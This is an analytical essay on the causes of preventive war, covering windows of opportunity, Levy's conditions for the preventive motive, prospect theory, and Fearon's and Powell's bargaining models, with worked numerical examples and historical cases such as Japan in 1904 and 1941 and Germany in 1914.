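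A government planning a preventive attack therefore has good reason to call it preemptive. Public opinion, like the law, is more lenient when an enemy attack seems imminent. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, Silverstone explains that a state about to be attacked is not obliged to absorb the first hit, whereas preventive war rests only on fear of the future. His *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2004) quotes President Harry Truman, who called preventive wars "weapons of dictators". The Carnegie Council essay that reports Reiter's count distinguishes preemption from prevention by the strength of the evidence, since a preemptor can usually point to stronger signs that the enemy will attack. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration used the word "preemptively" for action against threats whose time and place were still uncertain, and it defended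 the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the same terms. Gray suspects that some misuse of the word is deliberate, but thinks that most officials and commentators have simply confused the two ideas.

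## How windows of opportunity open and close

Strategists began to speak of "windows" in the 1970s, when Americans were arguing over whether Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy U.S. land-based missiles. In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera developed the metaphor into a theory and defined a window as a period in which a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. The state is losing a chance to attack successfully in a window of opportunity and becoming more vulnerable to attack by others in a window of vulnerability. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both at once.

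The United States faced only a window of opportunity in the early 1950s. Its defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which gave it a large lead over the Soviet Union that officials did not expect to keep. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered, in a message to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment. But American leaders expected their country to decline to parity, not inferiority, and had little fear of losing its independence. They took a harder line over Berlin, Korea and Indochina but did not attack. Van Evera thinks that the likely damage from a war, the disapproval of allies and the milder Soviet policy after Stalin's death also discouraged them from attacking.

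Some windows last for years and others for weeks, and Germany had one of each in 1914. Russia's arms programme would not be complete until 1917, which gave German leaders a window of about three years. Germany could also mobilise a month faster than Russia, so once both countries called up their armies, Germany had only a few weeks to use its head start.

### How windows raise the risk of war

If a declining state wants war soon, the rising state should want to put it off, and one might expect the two pressures to cancel out. Van Evera lists seven effects of windows, several of which help explain why this often fails to happen:

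1. The declining state may attack before the shift in power is complete.
2. It may take more risks even if it does not want a war, because a war now seems less terrible than one later. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, reasoned this way in July 1914 when he favoured crushing Serbia.
3. It puts little value on any settlement, since the rising state could break it once it is stronger. Arab leaders in Palestine in the 1930s had this fear about an agreement with the Zionists.
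4. Both sides come to expect war. Russian generals in 1914 knew that Germany had reason to fight before their arms programme was finished, which made them quicker to mobilise.
5. The rising state hides its aims until it is strong. In May 1933 Hitler declared that his one great task was to secure peace.
6. Governments rush negotiations or break them off. In 1812 the United States went to war with Britain while Napoleon was keeping British forces busy, just as Britain was about to concede the main American demand.
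7. After the shift, the risen state demands privileges to match its new power, and the other powers refuse. Germany's demand for a larger empire before 1914 is his example.

The third through sixth effects make it harder for the rising state to turn its wish for delay into a peaceful settlement. Concealment may keep the peace for a few years, as it did for Hitler, but it leaves other states unprepared if the rising state intends to attack.

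Van Evera accepts that windows can also prevent wars. A rising state may delay a fight until the dispute has faded, or a declining one may settle while it still has a strong bargaining position. He finds far more cases in which windows accompanied risky policies. However, his examples come mostly from wars and crises, so they probably understate how often windows close peacefully.

He examined Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54, and asked whether leaders who saw a window behaved as the theory predicts and gave its logic as their reason. They largely did. He did not test whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because measuring windows across history would take an enormous effort. His case studies are good evidence of how leaders reason when they think time is against them, but they cannot show how often such reasoning ends in war.

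### Why a favourable balance is not enough

In *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, had already asked how dangerous windows were. Van Evera describes the article as somewhat sceptical of the danger. Levy questioned how relevant it was to prevention, because Lebow's comparison of cases dealt more with opportunities created by a favourable balance of power than with fear of decline. It might therefore apply better to theories about the balance at a single moment than to theories about shifting power.

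An open window gives a state the chance to attack, but the preventive motive comes from expecting the window to close. Suppose a state is three times as strong as its neighbour and expects to remain so. It could win a war this year or in ten years, so it loses nothing by waiting to see whether war is necessary. Another state is only a third stronger than its neighbour and expects to lose that lead within four years. It has a smaller chance of victory, but its leaders have a reason to hurry.

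Lebow's earlier work supports the distinction. According to Van Evera, Lebow found in his 1981 book on international crises that fear of impending decline did much to motivate the states that provoked several confrontations. This finding is compatible with the scepticism about windows in his 1984 article if leaders often pass up an advantage they expect to keep but take large risks over one they expect to lose.

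Van Evera includes the expected decline in his definition of a window, so a stable lead does not count as one. Much of the apparent disagreement between him and Lebow may therefore arise because they use "window" for different situations.

### What closes a window

Gradual growth can close one state's window and open another's. Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany in 1933, so they had a window in which to stop German rearmament. Germany overtook their combined spending in 1935 and outspent them by about two to one in 1937 and 1938. By 1939 Britain and France were catching up, and they had about one and a half times Germany's industrial capacity, so Hitler had a window that would close once they fully mobilised their economies. In August 1939 he told his generals that the moment was more favourable than it would be in two or three years.

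Step-level shifts in power leave less time to act. The American oil embargo of July 1941 meant that Japan would run out of oil within two years at most, after which its navy could not fight. The embargo shifted the balance by weakening Japan, not by enlarging the American fleet. Japanese ministers were soon debating war under deadlines of weeks and sometimes days.

New alliances can change the military balance before any state builds more weapons. Levy notes that Germany's generals in 1914 were confident they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. A state that depends on temporary partners may also lose its window when the coalition breaks up. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because it had a rare opportunity to fight alongside Britain and France.

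A window may also depend on a war elsewhere. Germany's conquest of France and the Netherlands in 1940 left their Asian colonies almost undefended against Japan. Van Evera reports that Japanese leaders worried that Germany and Britain could quickly end this opportunity by reaching a settlement, and neither government would have needed to consult Tokyo.

### Japan and Russia in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War shows how several changes can combine to close a window. Russia was much larger than Japan, but most of its army was in Europe, thousands of kilometres from Korea and Manchuria, where the two countries were competing for control. Japan was close by and could use a large part of its strength there. As long as Russia found it hard to send forces east, Japan had a chance against a state that was stronger overall.

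According to Levy, three Russian projects alarmed Japanese leaders. The trans-Siberian railway would bring more troops east. A larger Far Eastern fleet would threaten the sea route Japan had to use to carry its army to the mainland. Russia was also fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base on the Manchurian coast, which would make the fleet there harder to destroy. Each project reduced a different Japanese advantage, and stopping one would not have stopped the others.

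In 1895, when Japan had more to gain by waiting, Baron Hayashi advised it to keep quiet, calm other countries' suspicions and build up its strength. By 1903 Japan's position in the region had improved, but Russia was adding to its local forces daily. Japan's general staff argued for war, warning, "If we let today's favorable opportunity slip by, it will never come again." In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur.

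The naval war suggests that Japan's window was real. According to 1914-1918-online, Japanese shelling in December 1904 sank all but one of the Russian battleships still anchored at Port Arthur. Russia had sent another fleet from the Baltic in October, but it did not approach Japan until May 1905, weakened by fuel problems, mutiny and disease. The Japanese fleet routed it at the Battle of Tsushima. If Russia had finished building up its eastern fleet before the war, it would have depended much less on ships that had to make a seven-month voyage.

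Japan's victory alone does not prove that its staff had judged the trend correctly. Van Evera also counts 1904 among the few wars in which the side that struck first gained a substantial advantage, so Japan may owe part of its success to surprise. But surprise would have helped Japan in any year, so Russia's growing strength in the east better explains why Japan's leaders thought they could not wait.

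### Thresholds that national totals miss

Russia was already a larger power than Japan in 1904, so the shift in its favor was a limited one. Levy thinks limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they carry the rival across an important threshold of military power. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example, but he also counts the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway as one.

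Suppose a large state has a million soldiers but can supply only 100,000 of them on a distant frontier, where a smaller neighbour can field 250,000. The neighbour outnumbers it there by 2.5 to 1. The large state then builds a railway that can supply 400,000 soldiers on the frontier, so it now outnumbers the neighbour there by 1.6 to 1, even though its army has not grown.

Yearly national figures would show almost no change. The Correlates of War project is a standard source for such figures. Levy recommends that researchers who use it keep its military, economic and population data separate instead of merging them into one index, and that they add measures of step-level shifts. Separate figures would still miss the effect of the railway, because they count a soldier in Warsaw the same as a soldier in Manchuria. Levy notes that arms sales are easier to measure.

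Whether a change in the ratio of forces opens or closes a window also depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs to win. Van Evera gives the example of a state that goes from being outnumbered two to one to outnumbering its rival two to one. If an attacker can win with an advantage of less than two to one, the rival could conquer the state before the shift and can be conquered by it afterwards. If an attacker needs three to one, neither state could conquer the other before or after the shift, so no window has opened or closed. By the same logic, a much smaller change could be decisive if it took one side just past the necessary ratio.

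Japanese naval planners had such a ratio in mind before Japan attacked the United States in 1941. They believed Japan had a chance of winning if its navy was at least half the size of the American one, since part of the American fleet was committed to the Atlantic and Japan would be fighting on the defensive. They expected the ratio to be 7 to 10 in late 1941, 5 to 10 in 1943 and 3 to 10 in 1944. The United States was ahead throughout, so there was no power transition, but the planners thought Japan would soon fall below the minimum it needed.

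The planners made this estimate before the war, so it is good evidence that the threshold mattered to them. In hindsight, almost any new weapon, base or railway that preceded a war can look like a threshold.

### Windows that were not there

Van Evera thinks real windows are rare and leaders often imagine them. He argues that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them, because their windows did not exist or were too small to use successfully. His examples of such disasters include France in 1792 and 1870, the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914 and Israel in 1956. He counts Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991 as successes.

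Leaders can be wrong about a window because they misjudge the trend or their chances in a war. Japan's leaders in 1941 were largely right about the trend, since American shipyards were about to outbuild theirs, but they were wrong to think they could defeat a country with about ten times their industrial power. Better intelligence about American shipbuilding would not have reassured them, because the figures that alarmed them were accurate. They needed a better estimate of how a war would go, but they apparently never discussed this seriously at their main policy conferences.

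A government that exaggerates its rival's growth makes a different mistake, which the rival may be able to correct by opening its own forces to inspection. Because Van Evera judges windows largely by whether the attack turned out well for the attacker, his list does not separate the two mistakes. It also does not rule out that a government had good reason to fear decline and would have done badly whether it fought or waited.

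He calls the cause of false windows an important puzzle, but part of the answer may be his argument elsewhere in the book that leaders regularly overestimate how easy conquest is. Leaders who think a small advantage is enough to conquer a country will see danger in small shifts of power and expect an early attack to succeed.

### When both sides think time is against them

When two states fear decline at once, as France and Prussia may have done in 1870, each may fear specific improvements in the other's army. The Prussian army's chief of staff wanted war before French military reforms took effect, while the French war minister wanted it before Prussia improved its rifles and copied the *mitrailleuse*, an early French machine gun.

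Levy suggests that the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 may be another case in which both sides had preventive motives. Japan feared that Russia's railway would strengthen Russia's position within a few years. Russia had some reason to worry about Japan, which was a rising power by most long-term measures, but it is less clear how far Russian leaders acted on that worry.

Mutual fear of decline removes an important restraint on war. A rising state normally has a reason to make concessions and delay conflict, even if the declining state doubts its promises. If both governments think they are declining, neither sees any advantage in waiting.

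A successful attack may also gain only a few years. Levy argues that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can soon rebuild, because the attacker would face the same problem again. A full war may not solve it either. Frederick the Great attacked Austria in 1740, partly because the death of its emperor had left it briefly weak, and took the rich province of Silesia. Austria then rebuilt its army and looked for allies to help win the province back. By 1756 Frederick thought he had to attack again before Austria and its allies were ready.

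Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 left the Russian army too weak to threaten Germany seriously for some years. Russia then began rebuilding its forces and modernising its railways, and by 1914 German generals expected it to finish within three years.

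## What makes the preventive motivation strong or weak

Germany's generals wanted to fight in 1914 before Russia finished rearming, but many governments have watched a rival catch up and never attacked it. To help explain the difference, Levy proposed in 1987 that the strength of the preventive motivation depends mainly on four things that leaders expect:

1. how fast their state will decline
2. how far behind the rival it will end up
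3. how likely a later war is
4. how likely they are to win a war now at an acceptable cost

In 2011 Levy added other conditions, such as the rival's intentions and the number of great powers. He thought the literature still consisted mostly of separate hypotheses, each linking one factor to war, with little theory about how the factors combine.

### The four expectations

A state in fast decline has little time to try alternatives to war, so a military response becomes more likely. Levy suggests that leaders also use the speed of the decline to judge how far it will go. They cannot know how strong a rival will be in fifteen years, but if its army grew by a tenth last year, they may assume that it will keep growing at that rate. This is risky because countries that are catching up often slow down later.

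The further a state expects to fall behind its rival, the worse it can expect a later war to go and the more it would have to concede to avoid one. A slightly weaker state can still inflict heavy losses on an attacker, but a state facing a rival three times as strong may have to accept most of the rival's demands. Leading states have more to lose than others because they have a disproportionate say in how the international system distributes benefits and influence.

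A state's decline can be fast but small, or slow but large. One state might lose a tenth of its relative strength within a year and then hold steady, while another loses half over thirty years. The first has less time to respond, but the second ends up in a worse position. Levy's hypotheses do not determine which decline is more likely to lead to war.

Decline matters much less if the rival is unlikely ever to use or threaten force. Levy expects leaders to take the possibility of a later war more seriously if the two states have a long rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute. Israel's leaders reacted strongly to Egypt's purchase of Czechoslovak arms in 1955 partly because they believed a "second round" of the war of 1948–49 was inevitable.

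Weak states rarely attack stronger ones that are pulling further ahead, partly because they have little chance of winning now. They may have the most to fear from the future, but a war would probably bring on the defeat they want to avoid. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the main exception.

A better chance of winning strengthens the motive only up to a point. A state that would almost certainly defeat a small but growing neighbour faces no immediate threat, so it has little reason to hurry. Levy also warned against overstating the role of military technology that favours the attacker, which Van Evera and others had linked to preventive war. Such technology makes the most difference when two states are nearly equal, which is when Levy expects the preventive motive to be weakest.

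### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation, not Levy's own, shows how these expectations combine. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the declining state, defeat is worth 0, and war reduces either value by 20, whenever it is fought. The state has a 0.7 chance of winning now and a 0.4 chance later. If it waits and no war comes, it must accept a settlement worth 60.

- War now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50.
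- War later is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20.
- If *p* is the chance of a later war, waiting is worth 20*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 40*p*.

War now looks better when 50 is greater than 60 − 40*p*, which happens once *p* exceeds 0.25. Leaders who think peace is three times as likely as war are therefore just at the point where attacking becomes attractive. The threshold moves if any of the assumptions change:

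| Assumption changed | War now | War later | Later settlement | War now looks better if the chance of a later war exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Later chance of winning is 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Later chance of winning stays at 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 60 | Never |
| Chance of winning now is 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.75 |
| War now costs 30 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Later settlement is worth 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

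The value of the later settlement can matter as much as the chance of war. If the settlement is worth less than 50, fighting now looks better even to leaders who are certain that peace would last, because they expect to concede so much in the settlement. The rising state could promise a better settlement, but the leaders would have to believe that it would keep the promise once it was stronger.

The example has only two dates, so it leaves out the speed of decline. If the chance of winning fell evenly from 0.7 to 0.4 over ten years, postponing a war by one year would reduce its value by only 3 points. Leaders could use the year to learn more about the rival or look for allies. If the chance fell that far within a year, they would have to decide almost at once.

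### Permanence, intentions and alternatives

Leaders are less likely to attack if they expect the rival's advantage to be temporary. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders saw Germany's advantage this way in the 1930s. By March 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, British leaders believed the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour. They expected British rearmament to reverse this shift by the end of the decade. They made concessions mainly to delay a war until Britain was stronger, and did not think concessions would prevent one in the end.

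Britain's case shows that expecting war is not enough to create a preventive motive. If a state has a 0.4 chance of winning now and a 0.6 chance later, the figures above make war worth 20 now and 40 later. Its leaders should therefore wait, even if they are certain war will come.

Silverstone argues that Britain and France held back in 1936 because their leaders feared that even a successful war would lack legitimacy at home and leave behind an unstable international order. Levy calls this an important argument that needs more evidence. Silverstone's argument is compatible with the explanation that Britain was buying time, since leaders can fear these consequences and also see advantages in waiting.

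The rival's intentions affect two of the figures in the example. Leaders who expect a friendly rival will think a later war unlikely and expect a better settlement. But intentions can change faster than armies, so a government that trusts its rival's present leaders may still worry about who will replace them in ten years, when the balance of power will be less favourable.

Allies, arms and economic recovery can all improve the state's prospects in a later war. An alliance that raised the chance of winning that war from 0.4 to 0.6 would double the threshold in the example, from 0.25 to 0.5. Israel's leaders tried to offset Egypt's new weapons by getting arms from France or the United States, and Levy thinks their failure to do so strengthened their incentive to attack.

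A limited strike requires a different calculation because the attacker wants to stop a particular gain in power and does not need to defeat the rival's whole army. Levy considers whether the strike would do enough damage, how strongly the target would respond, and how long it would need to rebuild. A strike might also discourage other countries from challenging the attacker or give them a reason to arm. Levy noted in 2011 that nobody had yet investigated when each happens.

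### Third parties and the number of great powers

A declining state's chance of winning depends partly on what other states do. Great powers tend to align against the strongest state, so if a leading power attacks a rising one, others may side with the rising power. The leading power may also have trouble finding allies. The historian Alfred Vagts, whom Levy cites, argued that an alliance could not easily undertake a preventive war. He thought such wars were essentially the work of a single autocratic power, acting alone or dominating its coalition.

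Vagts's argument is plausible because a rising state seldom threatens every potential partner equally, and those less threatened can let others do the fighting. Levy's main exception is a rising state with a revolutionary ideology, such as France in 1792, because it may make other great powers fear for their stability at home as well as their military position.

Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, develops a more integrated theory of decline and war between great powers. He assumes that states want security and cannot be sure of one another's future intentions, and he makes three main claims:

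- The state most likely to start a major war is one that is militarily dominant but declining.
- In a multipolar system, which has three or more great powers, major war is likely only if the declining state has a significant military lead. In a bipolar system, which has two, it may attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker.
- Major war becomes more likely when leaders expect their decline to be deep and inevitable.

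Levy adopts the hypothesis that the same shift in power is more likely to lead to preventive war in a bipolar system than in a multipolar one. A declining state in a multipolar system has a better chance of finding allies to deter its rival later. It also has more to fear from a costly war, because even a victory could leave it vulnerable to a third great power. In a bipolar system, all other states are too far behind the two leading powers to take much advantage of that weakness.

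Copeland tests the theory against the main bipolar cases before the twentieth century: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. In each, war broke out when the two powers were essentially equal. For multipolar systems, he cites estimates that Germany was almost as strong militarily as Britain, Russia and France combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as Britain and France together in 1939–40.

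The figures for 1939–40 measure armed strength that Germany had already built, so they are compatible with Britain and France's lead in industrial capacity. Copeland distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, meaning the resources from which a state can build its economy. A state that leads in military power but trails in the other two can expect its rival to outbuild it eventually. Increasing its military budget may delay the decline but will not stop it, which helps explain why a state with the strongest army may still be pessimistic.

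Other theorists, notably Kenneth Waltz and his followers, think bipolar systems are safer. They argue that two dominant powers are less likely to let small allies drag them into a major war, and they expect each to stand firm against the other and keep up its own forces. The Cold War, which ended without a major war, appears to support them. Copeland replies that the state that expected to decline started each of the key early crises of the Cold War, so the preventive motive was present even though none of these crises led to war.

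Nuclear weapons make the Cold War hard to use as evidence for either side. They raised the expected damage from a war so much that even a strong preventive motive might not have led to one. Copeland's older cases predate nuclear weapons, but only three are bipolar, and all three ended in war. They show that equal powers can fight in a bipolar system, but provide little evidence of how often declining states in such systems kept the peace.

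### How leaders judge losses

Leaders may not choose by averages, as the illustration assumes they do. Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory, an account of choice, from their experimental findings about gains and losses. Levy (2003) explains in *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* that, under this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position, and give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

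In *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), Levy reviews evidence that people who own an item typically demand about twice as much to sell it as they would pay to buy it. The evidence also shows that few people accept a bet with equal chances of winning and losing the same sum.

The reference point can affect a decision about war, as small changes to the earlier illustration show. Suppose leaders are certain that no later war will come, and the later settlement is worth 55. War now is still worth 50 on average, so a leader who maximised the average would wait.

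But if the leaders use their present position, worth 80, as their reference point, waiting means a sure loss of 25. War offers a 70 per cent chance of losing nothing, because victory is also worth 80 after war losses are subtracted, and a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. The average loss from war is 30, which is 20 per cent worse than the loss from waiting. In experiments with differences of about that size, most people preferred to gamble.

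Suppose the same leaders have already accepted decline and use the settlement of 55 as their reference point. War then offers a 70 per cent chance of gaining 25 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 75. Leaders who dislike losses would find this unattractive. The outcomes and odds are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the reference point.

Aversion to losses usually encourages people to leave things as they are, but it can make a declining state more willing to fight, because that state cannot keep its present position by doing nothing. Levy argues that people are drawn towards their reference point, which may no longer match their actual situation. He suggests that leaders adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses, and therefore take excessive risks to defend what they have recently acquired and to recover what they have recently lost.

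Levy is more confident in the experiments than in their application to international politics. Economists have objected that subjects made hypothetical choices with little reason to think hard and no chance to learn. Levy considers the differences between governments and laboratory subjects a much more serious problem. Cabinets make decisions collectively, and their opponents respond to what they do. People's usual willingness to gamble to avoid a loss may also disappear when the possible losses are catastrophic, as they would be in many wars.

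Prospect theory also doesn't explain how people choose their reference points. A historian who knows that a cabinet chose war can easily conclude that its members must have seen themselves as losing. To support this, the historian would need evidence from before the decision that shows what the leaders thought they were entitled to keep. Overestimating its chance of winning could also explain why a cabinet took the risk.

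### Brodie's objection and the leader's time horizon

Politicians' incentives give some support to Brodie's view that they rarely risk everything for a distant gain. Leaders who start a war suffer politically if it goes badly, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Levy accepts that electoral accountability may make leaders less concerned about a threat many years away.

Levy thinks preventive war may appeal to politicians more than Brodie suggests. Waiting, like war, is a gamble, since leaders do not know how far their state will decline, what the rival will want or whether allies will help. Leaders in a crisis often conclude that all their options are bad. Leaders of a declining state are also trying to avoid a loss, whereas Brodie described them as seeking a gain. If people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, Brodie's description makes preventive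 war seem stranger than it would to those leaders.

Levy also draws on research into how people compare the present with the future. Economists usually assume that people discount future outcomes at a constant rate, so each year of delay reduces an outcome's present value by the same proportion. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, review evidence that people depart from this pattern, for example by discounting gains more steeply than losses.

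The difference can be large over the periods that matter for preventive war. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders discount gains by 10 per cent a year and losses by 3 per cent. A gain of 100 ten years from now would be worth about 39 to them today, while a loss of 100 would count as about 74. A distant threat could therefore matter much more to them if they saw it as a loss than if they saw it as a forgone gain.

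Other evidence that Streich and Levy discuss supports Brodie. People tend to discount the immediate future heavily, so they may give too much weight to the immediate bad consequences of acting. A government might then agree that it must confront a rival in two years, but put off doing so when the time comes. Streich and Levy apply this tendency to repeated games of cooperation, not to preventive war, but casualties and political opposition are immediate bad consequences of the same general kind.

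Brodie's claim therefore reasonably describes what usually restrains politicians, but it is too strong if it means that they will hardly ever take such a gamble. Levy's evidence shows why some might, but not how often they do. He gives Japan in 1941 as a good example of leaders who accepted great risks because they expected their country to lose power and face a bleak future.

### Belief that war is inevitable

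Leaders who are certain that war will come do not expect to receive the later settlement, so they need only compare war now with war later. In the original illustration, war is worth 50 now and 20 later, but even a tiny decline would make war now the better choice. If the chance of winning fell only from 0.70 to 0.69, war would be worth 50 now and 49 later.

Levy finds this fatalism in several of the best-known cases. Frederick the Great thought war was inevitable before he attacked in 1756. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian and then the German general staff, advised preventive action against France in 1867 and Russia in 1887, and Levy thinks a similar belief contributed. His nephew of the same name, chief of staff in 1912, said, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better."

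Fatalism is especially dangerous because leaders who are certain that war is coming may dismiss a rival's conciliatory offer as a way to gain time, even though the offer should lower their estimate of the chance of war. Levy suggests that a limited attack depends less on fatalism because it carries fewer risks than a full war. Leaders might order one when they think a later war is possible but far from certain.

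### Military influence

Levy also proposed in 1987 that the influence of military leaders on policy is a factor. Officers are responsible for winning the next war, so they have good reason to compare present forces with future ones. Diplomats and politicians may pay more attention to the chance that the war will never happen. In the illustration, officers would concentrate on the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and might neglect the settlement worth 60.

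Germany is Levy's main example. Bismarck had resisted his generals, but after he left office in 1890 the army gradually became dominant. Civilian leaders still rejected demands for preventive war in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912. By 1914 the pressure was much stronger, and political leaders who knew little about military planning tended to defer to the generals. Vagts thought the younger officers in Germany and Austria were the most eager for war.

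It is hard to say how much military influence mattered in 1914, because Russia's recovery had also given civilians more reason to worry. The same generals might have failed again if Russia had still been as weak as in 1905. The earlier refusals do show that a general staff's wish for preventive war is not enough to start one while civilian leaders are willing and able to overrule it.

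## Why a rising and a declining state may fail to reach a bargain

Levy explained why leaders of a declining state might want to fight while they still can. But the rising state is usually the weaker side at that point, so it has good reason to avoid a war. It could offer territory, money or trade in return for peace, and since war would harm both states, there should be some offer that both prefer to fighting. Levy's account does not explain why they fail to agree on one.

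Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any explanation of war between rational governments has to answer this question. He noted that Levy had raised the issue in 1987, but thought that only Van Evera had analysed it at any length. Fearon's approach, which treats war as a failure of bargaining, has since become standard. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, judge that in widely used textbooks it has displaced the older view that states simply seek victory.

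### Why a deal should exist

Fearon imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they do not agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to states of unequal strength. Suppose state A would win a war over a prize worth 1 with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states cA and cB. A prefers any share above *p* − cA to war, and B would rather let A have any share below *p* + cB than fight. Fearon calls the gap between the two the bargaining range. If A is strong, the range favours A, but it exists as long as war costs something.

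Fearon assumed that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling. The second assumption is doubtful if, as Levy suspected, leaders facing losses take more risks. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a better outcome than war exists even without these assumptions. Two governments that like to gamble, or that are fighting over something indivisible, could draw lots with the same odds of winning as a war and avoid the destruction. They do not do so because the loser could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

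### Secrets and promises

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each has private information about its own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders underestimated the Japanese army. Japanese leaders could not easily correct the mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe their boasts and explaining their war plan in detail might have ruined it. So even this war, which Levy uses as a leading example of preventive logic, may also have had another cause.

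The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later want to break. A rising state might sincerely offer not to exploit its future strength, but no authority above states can hold it to the offer. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Austria-Hungary before 1914. To avoid a preventive attack, Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where Russian pressure threatened to break up the Austrian empire. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

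The Russian promise would have been worthless even if everyone had understood Russia's aims perfectly. Powell therefore thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. He argues that British leaders in the 1930s became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Fearon's later work on civil wars supports this view, since the two sides usually know each other's strength well after a few years of war but often keep fighting.

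Levy thought declining states fear both a later war and the concessions they would have to make to avoid one. In Fearon's model only the concessions matter, because war will still be costly after the shift in power and the two states should again be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon points out that if Iraq had kept Kuwait in 1990 and gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States but would have had great power over the price of oil.

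Many of the leaders Levy studied expected a later war. Fearon's model explains why they might attack even if that expectation was wrong, but not why they held it. Explaining that would require another factor, such as private information or a further shift in power.

### A two-period example

A simplified version of Fearon's model has only two periods, today and tomorrow. A is the declining state and B the rising one, and in each period they divide a prize worth 1. A would win a war today with probability pH, but its chance falls to pL tomorrow. A war today settles both periods, because the winner takes both prizes, and each state pays for the war only once. The steps are as follows:

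1. If A fights today, it can expect 2pH − cA.
2. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1.
3. Tomorrow B could get 1 − pL − cB by fighting, so it will not settle for less. This leaves A with at most pL + cB.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + pL + cB to A.

A fights if 2pH − cA is greater than 1 + pL + cB. Rearranged, the condition for war is:

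**2pH − pL > 1 + cA + cB**

Suppose that A has a 0.8 chance of winning today and that war costs each side 0.05.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Value to A of war today | Most that A can get from peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.35 | War |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.55 | A is indifferent |
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 1.65 | A bargain is possible |

War is wasteful even in the first row. B can expect only 0.35 from it, so the two states together get 1.9 out of a possible 2. Both would do better under a treaty that gave A 0.8 of the prize each day, for a total of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. B would sign it today. But tomorrow B would get only 0.2 under the treaty and could get 0.65 by fighting, so A has no reason to believe B would keep it.

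The example makes peace more attractive to A by assuming that A gets the best terms B would accept tomorrow. Fearon assumed instead that the rising state makes the demands and offers terms the declining state is barely willing to accept. A would then get only pL − cA tomorrow. In the last row of the table, peace would be worth 1.55 to A, the same as war.

The number of periods also matters. Suppose the two states divide a third prize the day after tomorrow, and A's chance of winning is still 0.6 that day. War today is now worth 2.35 to A, while peace is worth at most 2.25, so the bargain fails. B can still give A only one day's prize before B becomes stronger, and that is now too little to make up for what A expects to lose afterwards.

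Fearon's model has infinitely many periods. If leaders care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the one-time loss from war is trivial compared with everything they stand to gain, and even a small permanent loss of power can make them fight. That seems too pessimistic. Powell thinks it may be more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. Patient states then fight only if the shift in power is large compared with the damage. If war destroyed a tenth of the prize, A's chance of winning would have to fall by more than about 11 percentage points for war to occur. If it destroyed half, war would never be worth fighting, however large the shift.

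### Powell's general condition

Powell found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. In each, bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting.

In the two-period example, the total is 2, and war today is worth 1.55 to A and 0.35 to B, which leaves a surplus of 0.1. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.3 tomorrow, the value of war to B rises from 0.35 to 0.65. This gain of 0.3 exceeds the surplus, so the states fight. If A's chance falls only to 0.6, the states can reach a deal, because war is worth 0.35 to B on both days. B's odds are better tomorrow, but only enough to offset having one fewer prize to win.

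The condition shows why a rapid shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one. A rising state may be able to compensate its rival for a slow shift by making new concessions in each period, but it has much less to offer before a sudden shift.

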